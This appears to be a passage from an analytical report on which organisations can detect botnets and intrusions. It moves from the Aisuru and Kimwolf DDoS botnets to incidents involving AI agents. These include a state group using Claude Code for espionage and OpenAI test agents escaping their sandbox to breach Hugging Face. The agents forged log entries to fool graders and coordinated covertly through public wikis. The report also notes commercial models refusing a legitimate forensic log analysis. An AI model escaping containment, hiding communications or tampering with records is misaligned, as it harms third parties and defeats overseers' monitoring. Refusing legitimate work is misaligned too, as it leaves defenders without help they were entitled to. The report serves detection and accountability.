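Synthient's numbers imply about six addresses per device in a week. CNews' *Эксперты StormWall выявили ключевые тренды в области DDoS-атак в России* (2026) reports a claim by StormWall, a Russian DDoS protection company, that it saw a botnet of 9.4 million addresses in July 2026. At the same ratio, that botnet would have had about 1.6 million devices.

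Counts of attacks differ even more. XLab observed 1.7 billion attack commands from Kimwolf in three days, according to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025), while the total in US court papers is just over 25,000. XLab may have counted each command once for every device that received it, in which case 1.7 billion would come to fewer than 1,000 separate commands, each sent to 1.8 million devices.

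The companies also disagree about which botnet launched the 29.7 Tbps attack. Cloudflare attributed it to Aisuru, and Synthient to Kimwolf. Peterson describes Kimwolf's attacks of more than 30 Tbps as roughly three times the previous record, which is inconsistent with Cloudflare's earlier measurement.

### The botnet that outranked Google

In late October 2025, the botnets' domain names began appearing at the top of Cloudflare's public list of the most popular domains, ahead of Google's and Apple's. Cloudflare bases this ranking on queries to its public resolver. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) explains that infected devices began looking up their controllers through that resolver instead of Google's in early October.

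Renee Burton of the DNS security company Infoblox said many people were wrong to conclude from the ranking that infected devices now outnumbered ordinary ones. The ranking counted queries for domain names, and most devices store the answer for a while before sending another query. A bot that looks up its controller once a minute produces 1,440 queries a day, as many as 144 phones that each look up google.com ten times. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the attacker was generating huge numbers of queries, perhaps to influence the ranking but also to attack the resolver.

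Alex Greenland, who runs the security firm Epi, blamed Cloudflare, which had said that its ranking reflected human use and excluded automated traffic. Some browsers and security tools treat highly ranked domain names as safe, so a malicious one at the top could do serious harm.

Cloudflare first redacted most of each name, partly for privacy, since one was a street address in Massachusetts. It also added a warning that the list could contain malicious domains. A few days later it removed the names from the web page, though one was still in first place in the downloadable version. Prince said the company was making the ranking "smarter".

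Removing the names was reasonable because people use the list as a sign of trust, but it also deprived outsiders of a rare look at a botnet through a private company's data. Greenland proposed two lists, one based on human use and one on raw query counts, which would have solved both problems.

Observers could see the domain names but misread them. Krebs first attributed them to Aisuru, then wrote in January that he and other experts had probably mistaken some of Kimwolf's early activity for Aisuru's. Cloudflare's analysts had noticed on 27 October that .su, the old Soviet domain ending, was being queried from more networks than any other ending, and they linked its busiest names to an online game. Krebs pointed out that Minecraft servers were among Aisuru's most frequent targets.

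### After the takedown

On 19 March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says the four had infected more than three million devices. It thanks 20 organisations outside law enforcement, including Cloudflare, Lumen, Synthient, XLab and the nonprofit Shadowserver, but no academic observatory.

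Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, on 20 May, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026). Canada and the United States have both charged him, and he had earlier denied running Kimwolf. Peterson linked him to the controller by comparing its login records with those of his Google and Discord accounts. The affidavit also accuses him of sending police to Brundage's home by falsely reporting a robbery. Brundage, a student with a small company, is poorly placed to bear that risk.

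Security experts told Peterson that Kimwolf was already active again, with smaller attacks. The companies' data do not show how much the takedown achieved. Cloudflare recorded 130 attacks above 1 Tbps in the first quarter of 2026, and Cloudflare (2026) reported 805 in the second, which began less than two weeks after the takedown. Cloudflare (2026) reported 251 for the third quarter and suggested that the takedown might be the reason for the drop. The takedown may have contributed, but it does not easily explain why attacks first rose sixfold.

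Nokia, whose Deepfield unit helped with the operation, reported that Kimwolf had split into more than 20 competing botnets. In Nokia's data, the number of endpoints taking part in DDoS attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* repeats these figures and adds results from its own scans. Just after the takedown, those scans found about 500 fewer exposed devices of the kind Kimwolf targeted, but the number later recovered. The drop is weak evidence about the botnet as a whole, because most of its millions of devices were behind routers.

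### How much a few companies can see

Cloudflare says it protects more than 20 per cent of the web. Independent figures are older and measure different things. After the attack on Dyn, Aqsa Kashaf and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied how much the 100,000 most popular websites relied on outside companies. They found in 2020 that the three largest providers of DNS, content delivery or certificates could affect between 50 and 70 per cent of these sites. This measures dependence, so it is only a rough guide to what these companies can observe.

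Also in 2020, Giovane Moura and colleagues examined the DNS queries received by the operators of .nl and .nz, the Dutch and New Zealand domains. More than 30 per cent came from the networks of five companies: Amazon, Cloudflare, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The figure includes queries from the companies' cloud customers as well as their public resolvers. It excludes queries that a resolver answers from its cache, so it does not measure the share of users' lookups that these companies handle.

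The best-known estimate of how traffic is divided among companies comes from Sandvine, which sells traffic management equipment. It attributed 57 per cent of the traffic it measured in 2021 to six companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Netflix. Much of that traffic was video, so the figure is a poor guide to how many attacks these companies could detect. Companies that run AI models are another private source of measurements, with records that no network operator has.

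Concentrating measurement in a few companies has advantages for defence. Once a botnet has attacked one Cloudflare customer, Cloudflare can block it for all of them. Cloudflare also offers internet providers a free list of the attacking addresses in their networks, and more than 800 networks have signed up. Synthient lets anyone check whether their home IP address has appeared among Kimwolf's, and has published a list of affected TV boxes.

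Outsiders still cannot check most of the numbers. Peterson relied on "private sector reporting" for Kimwolf's size and its largest attacks. He could verify the seized attack logs because victims confirmed that attacks had hit them at the recorded times. No such check exists for the 31.4 Tbps record. PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026) took the number from a report Cloudflare sent to the magazine.

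Companies that sell protection benefit when attacks look large and frequent. Yoachimik and Pacheco end their report by arguing that older defences are too slow and presenting Cloudflare's service as the alternative. Their measurements may still be accurate, and a 35-second attack is too short for a person to respond to. But the totals depend heavily on each company's customers and definitions. Cloudflare counted 23.2 million network-layer attacks in the first half of 2026, while Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) reports that Netscout counted 9.1 million, almost a quarter more than a year earlier. Link11, a European competitor, recorded a 42 per cent fall in attacks, according to ITPro's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (2026).

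Companies can also withdraw data that researchers rely on. In 2022 the security company Rapid7 ended unrestricted public access to its internet scans, citing privacy law. The same year, Amazon closed Alexa, whose website ranking Kashaf and colleagues had used.

### The trade in flow records

Some companies sell data about other people's connections. Team Cymru, which helped with the March takedown, gives internet providers information about threats in return for flow records, the news site Motherboard reported in 2021. A year later, Motherboard reported that the US Navy, Army, Cyber Command and a defence security agency had together paid at least $3.5 million for Augury, a Team Cymru product marketed as covering more than 90 per cent of the world's internet traffic.

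Flow records help investigators because they can show who connected to a rented server before it attacked anyone, but they can also reveal which websites a person visits. Senator Ron Wyden asked three departments' inspectors general to investigate government purchases of this data after a whistleblower complained that the Navy's criminal investigators were using it without a warrant. The Navy said its investigators did not need one. Team Cymru replied that its Augury product contained only a limited sample of traffic, had no subscriber information, and was not designed to target individuals. The company also offers some free services, including reports to national CERTs about problems in their countries.

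In December 2023 General Nakasone confirmed in a letter to Wyden that the NSA buys flow records too, including records of connections between two machines in the United States. He said the agency used them for cybersecurity, such as protecting defence contractors. The purchases gave the NSA some access to the kind of domestic traffic he had called a blind spot after SolarWinds. Ordinary customers could buy similar data from a company, but a university would need a large budget or the company's goodwill.

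### Public observatories and their budgets

Public observatories publish more and charge less, but they could have recorded only fragments of Aisuru and Kimwolf.

| Observatory | Main source of money | Access | What it could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIDA | US government research grants, with some income from members | Free for academics; companies pay | Random scanning; victims' replies to forged packets |
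| RouteViews | Research grants, the University of Oregon and donated hosting | Free | Routes that disappear when an attack overloads a network |
| M-Lab | Google and other sponsors | Free | Slower connections in households that run a speed test |
| RIPE NCC | Fees from about 20,000 member networks | Free; volunteers who host probes earn credits for their own measurements | Servers that stop responding or respond late |

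Measurement Lab (M-Lab), started in 2009 by Google, the think tank New America and academic researchers, publishes results from speed tests that people run on their own connections. Aisuru's outgoing traffic was heavy enough to disrupt US internet providers that were not its targets. Speed tests might therefore show the side effects of an attack, but they would not identify the botnet.

RIPE NCC's income is the most predictable of the four, because networks in its region need addresses and pay for membership anyway. But its members vote on the fees every year, and some would rather pay less than fund measurements. CAIDA and RouteViews depend partly on the US National Science Foundation. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half, and Congress rejected most of that cut in January 2026.

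A team that wanted to repeat the Mirai study for Kimwolf would need Cloudflare's attack logs, Lumen's traffic records and Synthient's data from the proxy services. Each company could refuse, so more money would not give these observatories the missing data.

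## Two intrusions run by AI agents: the 2025 espionage campaign and Hugging Face in 2026

Model providers can log the instructions people give an AI model, its answers, and the commands it issues through software tools. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign through its records. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI understood its own alerts.

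### GTG-1002, September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

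The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the next stage.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the pace and pattern of the requests, which numbered in the thousands at the peak and often came several a second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

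Anthropic does not say how it calculated the percentage. In its two worked examples, Claude spent one to six hours on a task and the operators spent 2 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was at most about 14 per cent, but the human share of the decisions would be much larger, since people picked the victims and approved the break-ins.

The campaign's length eventually led to its detection. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified authorities and affected organisations.

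These records also had limits. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so a log entry of a successful break-in was not proof of one. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude. It found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, and Anthropic could not see those teams' work if they used other tools.

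Anthropic mentions no target or network operator that noticed the campaign before Anthropic did. It names no victims, so outsiders cannot ask them whether they noticed it. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, so a target's logs would have contained familiar kinds of scans and logins. Their speed would have been the main clue that an AI agent was behind them.

Critics objected mainly to the lack of evidence that others could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report contained no technical indicators, such as the attackers' addresses or domain names. Unlike FireEye, which had published the SolarWinds attackers' domain, Anthropic gave other defenders nothing to search for, though it may have given more detail to the authorities and the companies it notified. The report does not give the evidence for blaming the Chinese state. Anthropic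 also had to correct its announcement, which had first claimed thousands of requests per second.

Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told *Ars Technica* that he did not believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. OpenAI's agents have since done comparable work in the Hugging Face intrusion without anyone directing the individual steps, which makes Tentler's objection much weaker but does not answer Beaumont's.

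### OpenAI's alerts, May to July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills with 898 tasks, each requiring a model to exploit a known flaw in a program. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it ran the agents without its usual safeguards, on machines meant to be cut off from the internet. The test includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. They found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and later used the same server to get past the network restrictions.

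| Date (2026) | Signal | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | Port-sweep alert | OpenAI's responders | They traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Alert about the package server's outage | OpenAI's responders | They rebuilt the server; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
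| 11–13 July | Correlated security signals | Hugging Face | Its team cut off the agents on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Everyone | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual activity by internal accounts | OpenAI's responders | They began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Matching credentials and a shared outside account | Both companies | They linked the two investigations; OpenAI went public on 21 July |

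In a port sweep, a machine attempts a series of connections to find out which services it can reach. The alert of 27 June was correct, and the responders traced its source. They found that the agents were exchanging messages through the package server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not give their reason, but a sweep may have looked like normal behaviour in a hacking test.

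By then the agents had held administrator access to the server since the previous evening. Responders discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had brought the server down. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI's incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although the team that saw it in May and the responders of 27 June knew of it. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents were back on the internet.

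OpenAI lists no alert for the days when its agents were inside Hugging Face. The 19 July alert came from a separate attack by agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Between that alert and the first shutdowns, those agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and made a routine request for Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI realised it was responsible.

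Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI does not say when, and Hugging Face may have had evidence pointing to OpenAI for days without recognising it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, reported that an AI agent was responsible but could not identify whose it was.

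Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, expects that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. It might also have taken longer to sort out, because the companies quickly linked the intrusion to the model only after OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face. If the developer had kept quiet, by choice or on its government's orders, Hugging Face would have had only a hostname and an account to trace.

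### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the detection. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry. A blocked request, an odd login and a new device on the internal network might each be harmless, but together they can point to an intruder. The company discovered the compromise by correlating several such signals.

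The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action was almost 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access. In less than 13 of those hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

Accounts differ on why the response was not faster. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several tools produced signals but nothing correlated them during the attack. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that the system did correlate them, but did not raise the alert's priority or page on-call staff. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* agrees with Hatagale. Their version fits Hugging Face's own disclosure better,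 since the company credited correlation with the discovery and announced that serious alerts would page someone within minutes on any day of the week. All three are secondhand accounts of Hugging Face's timeline, and they agree that the warning signs received too little priority.

There were other warnings before and during the intrusion. Kaspersky notes that Hugging Face's defences blocked many of the agents' attempts over several days, but nobody reacted. One stolen key was used to register 181 devices on the company's private network without setting off an alert. According to SANS, a security training organisation, each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation.

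The intrusion at Hugging Face also caused no outage to draw attention, whereas the overloaded server at OpenAI had forced someone to look. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira said the agent sent destructive commands to the cloud system only as simulations (Fortune, 2026).

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which had failed. While fighting the intrusion, its team retrieved logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base, then matched them with Hugging Face's own logs. The total is therefore a minimum, and it includes preparations that Hugging Face could not have observed through its own monitoring. More than a quarter of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had extracted anything from its servers.

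| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity, according to noze |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, staying in, removing traces |

Hatagale counts only 56 actions that moved data out, or 0.3 per cent of the total. The company explains in the timeline, which skybrian quotes at length in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that the noise of thousands of failed attempts had hidden the successful route. A person could not practically have read all the logs, so Hugging Face used language models to analyse them. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from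 an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. The agents had also disguised much of their data. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the investigators could identify after decoding it.

### Commands sent through ordinary websites

The controllers of Conficker, Mirai and the SolarWinds backdoor used their own domain names or addresses, which defenders could look up, block or take over. OpenAI's agents did not set up a server to exchange commands and results. According to noze, they used a web service that records incoming requests, sites for sharing text and files, and public datasets on Hugging Face itself.

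A network operator who recorded such a connection would find little wrong with it. The DNS query is for a name that many other customers look up, and it returns the usual addresses. The website's certificate is genuine. The flow record contains a short exchange with a large hosting company. Encryption hides which page the machine requested, and the operator would usually need to see that page to tell an attacker's message from a programmer's notes.

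Lists of malicious domains do not help because these sites have excellent reputations, as noze points out. Defenders also cannot turn a popular site into a sinkhole. Its operator can delete the attacker's page, but the agents had used more than a hundred single-use addresses at one service alone and could move to another channel when they lost one.

Some of the traffic looked even more ordinary. OpenAI reports that compromised Hugging Face servers checked a public dataset on Hugging Face for new commands every five seconds. These servers' job was to process datasets from Hugging Face. Requests at such regular intervals can reveal an intruder, but plenty of legitimate software also checks for updates on a fixed schedule.

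The intrusion also produced little traffic. On the busiest day, the recovered actions averaged one every 11 seconds, while a single machine infected with Code Red sent about 11 probes a second. One action can cause many connections, and the regular checks for commands added more, but the total was still very small compared with the normal traffic of a company whose business is distributing large files. Network telescopes and route collectors would probably have recorded nothing.

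Kaspersky recommends that server owners block all outgoing connections a server does not need. This would have stopped the SolarWinds backdoor. Where it is too difficult, Kaspersky recommends blocking at least the public sites that attackers often misuse. The operators of the websites could also have read what the agents posted, if they had had a reason to look.

### What the provider's records added

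Hugging Face's timeline describes the intruder as one autonomous agent, but OpenAI's records show that hundreds were involved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

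Wijk and colleagues also found from the reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many already had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the program would check how they had obtained them. Hugging Face had first concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, which was sensible, since the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with such solutions.

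This belief led the agents to tamper with their own records. In about 90 of the transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent, Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had disguised one command as another, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two findings may concern different records, but Wijk and colleagues could not compare them because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Forged entries would matter for any detector that relies on a provider's logs, as tampering did at DigiNotar.

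The independent review did not cover how OpenAI had handled its alerts. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but most of the public evidence about the missed warnings is OpenAI's own account. That account is unflattering, which makes it more believable, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. noze noted that no outside forensic investigation had confirmed Hugging Face's reconstruction. The two companies' timelines also differ in places. noze, following Hugging Face, reports that the agents ran commands on the outside machine from 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first such command to 08:30.

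OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which checks the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly on the message board. But OpenAI made this claim about a known case, after improving the monitoring, and it does not say how many false alarms the monitoring produces.

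Its new procedure deals more directly with what went wrong in June. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert from this monitoring and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The responders on 27 June already knew their alert was true, so a comparable rule for network alerts would have required them to stop the run.

Anthropic and OpenAI both had detailed records, but used them differently. Anthropic was watching for customers who misused its model, and eventually noticed a long campaign. OpenAI was running the agents itself, in a test where attacks were expected, and did not yet monitor the reasoning of such research runs as it does now. If attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider would have such records. Detection would then depend on the victims and on any records from the networks between them and the attackers. Hugging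 Face considered that possibility in its disclosure of 16 July, when it still did not know which model had attacked it.

### Who noticed the other uses of outside accounts

OpenAI's investigation also found activity at other companies. From 9 to 13 July, the agents used a password that had leaked online to store data and attack tools in a customer's account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The outside machine they used as a base belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal has confirmed that its platform was not compromised. OpenAI mentions no warning from either service.

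An earlier case at Hugging Face went unreported for longer. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research found access keys that six Hugging Face users had exposed. The agents used the keys to create a repository and to put a small application on the site that relayed their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the July intrusion. It published these details in its technical report about three months after the event. By comparison, Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July, three days after the agents' last action, and Anthropic reported on GTG-1002 about two months after discovering it. The six users could in principle have noticed changes in their accounts that they had not made, but OpenAI does not report that any of them did.

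## AI agents on a German wiki, 2026: found by outsiders from public traces

In May and June 2026, another group of OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 posts on public websites, most of them on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The wiki kept public logs of edits and visits. Four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found the posts in late August and published their report on collusion.wiki on 4 September. They had no access to OpenAI's records.

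### Answers left for other agents

The agents had to answer questions by searching the web. One agent had almost 16 minutes for its first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, then only 65 seconds for a follow-up. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that learned its next question during the break could look up the answer in advance. According to the researchers, the agents were supposed to read the web without posting anything, but they found a way to write to some older sites.

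The researchers traced the first attempts, on a different wiki, to 11 May. The first successful edit on DseWiki followed on 24 May. The wiki was 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the previous decade. At first the agents posted lists of useful links, which a moderator removed as spam on 2 June, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. On 16 June they began writing to one another directly. They made about 13,000 edits in the following week, or one every 47 seconds on average. When one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it created a backup page whose name started with ZZZ. The agents stopped on 22 June and returned only briefly on 1 and 2 July.

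Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests they may have been in training at the time. If using the wiki improved their results, training could have reinforced that behavior, and later agents would have had it from the start.

The researchers found the wiki because they were looking for a site like it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, what kinds of websites such agents might be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis. When they asked for examples, it named the software on which DseWiki's software was based.

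### From the posts to OpenAI

The most obvious clue was the agents' names. The agents used more than 3,700, and about half of the users had names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter), the Reuters story that broke the news. The names are weak evidence on their own, because anyone can choose any name on an open wiki and models from other companies have sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT.

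About 17,000 edits on DseWiki seemed to come from agents, and 98.5 per cent of these came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service. OpenAI relies heavily on Azure, but so do many other customers. If OpenAI always ran such agents on Azure, and one in five other bot operators did too, the finding would multiply the odds that OpenAI ran these agents by five. That would be evidence, but far from proof. Microsoft could look up which customer was using an address at a given time, but outsiders cannot.

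OpenAI's page-fetching tool usually requested a page within minutes of an edit to it. The researchers counted 380,901 requests in June from the addresses OpenAI publishes for the tool, about one every seven seconds. These requests are good evidence that the agents were using an OpenAI model, because hardly anyone else could have known about a page that was only minutes old, and a stranger could not easily have faked the requests. But ChatGPT also uses this tool when a customer asks it to read a page, so the requests do not show who gave the agents their task.

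From 21 June, visitors came to the wiki from 13 addresses in blocks that the public address registry lists under OpenAI's name. They moved around the site as people do. The researchers attributed another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because of similar behaviour, which is less certain evidence than a registry entry. The visits show that people at OpenAI were reading the wiki the day before the agents stopped, but they do not prove that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

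All four findings would also fit an outside customer whose agents misbehaved until OpenAI noticed and cut them off. The researchers considered this unlikely because running so many agents for six weeks would have been expensive, and they could not find the tasks in any public test. They also thought that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked at least one of the techniques the agents tried. These are reasonable arguments about what a customer would or could do, but the researchers could not settle the question from the wiki's logs. The agents might also have stopped suddenly on 22 June because the test or training run had ended.

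### What OpenAI confirmed

Two sources familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to the report because Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it before publication. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also disputed the view of Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to a hacking attempt.

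OpenAI confirmed the central claim the next day. Its statement, reprinted in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, said that "our agents wrote to several internet sites", which ruled out an outside customer as their operator. The company said it had considered the episode an instance of misalignment, meaning that the models did not behave as intended, and similar to cases already described in its research publications. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. The dpa report *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* notes that OpenAI did not comment on details such as the agents' impersonation of an administrator.

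The statement did not say when OpenAI had found out. If the researchers are right about the visits on 21 June, some employees knew 75 days before the story appeared and six days before OpenAI's responders decided that a port sweep did not justify stopping the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 posts over several weeks. The visits suggest that the company noticed four weeks after the first successful edit.

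Regulators may have learned of the incident before the public did. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. She writes that EU law requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days and the most severe within two. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the case before or after the researchers contacted Reuters. No US law required the company to disclose the incident.

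On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment and described six more incidents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In April 2026 a group of agents had trouble sharing files, so one of them uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link. Another incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the public learned of it. Under the framework, OpenAI's researchers report such cases to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with others, but disclosure still depends largely on its own judgement.

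### The search for more sites

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, began sharing more sites within hours of the report's publication. He had given the researchers' data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how he and other volunteers, who call themselves Swarmchasers, traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these had only a few posts, and the volunteers could not link most of them to any company.

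In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Many looked for text that matched the German wiki, the same or similar usernames, or the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, found traces on at least 10 sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify each claim, but the investigators it spoke to all put the number above 10, and most identified the same core set of sites.

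Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. If the same long, meaningless string appears on two unrelated sites in the same week, the posts almost certainly have a common source, unless one site copies pages from the other. A name like "OpenAIResearcher" is much weaker evidence, as are lookups of cancer rates in Iowa, which students also make. Many of the investigators began with the same wiki data, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Since 4 September, anyone could have planted matching text as a joke, so a match is useful only if the site's own records date it to before the report appeared.

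The traces included close to 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded agents' requests for crime data, including someone else's access key, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026). None of the small sites' owners answered Reuters, so outsiders could not compare these traces with the sites' private logs.

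A month later, the Wikimedia Foundation, a much larger site operator that runs Wikipedia, reported similar activity in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). The foundation investigated and found edits that it attributes to OpenAI's agents, almost all in test areas that ordinary readers do not see. It also found millions of automated requests. The agents' traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its data services in May. The foundation found no sign that the agents had used its sites to coordinate, and it complained that it was difficult to identify who was responsible.

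Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reports that OpenAI had not verified that its agents contributed to the outage.

### Why nobody raised the alarm in June

The moderator noticed the posts nine days after the first one and was right to remove them. Old wikis attract a lot of automated advertising, and it makes little difference to someone cleaning up a site whether a bot is advertising or collecting statistics on construction wages. By mid-June, the agents were writing new pages faster than the moderator could delete the old ones. Helmut Leitner, the retired Austrian developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said the moderator spent hours on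 the cleanup. Wiener Zeitung's *Angriff auf österreichische Website* reported that OpenAI had not contacted Leitner by 9 September, although he had posted a notice about the agents on DseWiki's front page.

An automatic alarm would have been easy to build for this one site, which had averaged two edits a year. A threshold of ten edits a day would have triggered it by 16 June at the latest. But no organisation monitors thousands of dormant wikis for sudden activity, and one that did would mostly find ordinary spam and would have to read the posts to tell agent activity apart from it. The evidence was public, as it was with the certificates for 1.1.1.1, but nobody was responsible for checking it.

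Network telescopes and route collectors could not have detected the agents' activity, because it consisted of ordinary web requests to a working website. Incident databases did not detect it either, because they depend on news reports. The entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates from the day of the Reuters story, and its AI-generated summary wrongly places the events in 2024.

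Small sites' lack of staff only partly explains this. Wikimedia has security teams, but it looked for OpenAI's agents only after other organisations had disclosed incidents. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, wants AI companies to make their agents easy for site owners to recognise. OpenAI already did this for its page-fetching tool by publishing the addresses the tool uses, but the edits on DseWiki came from Azure addresses, which did not identify the customer.

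### If the logs had been private

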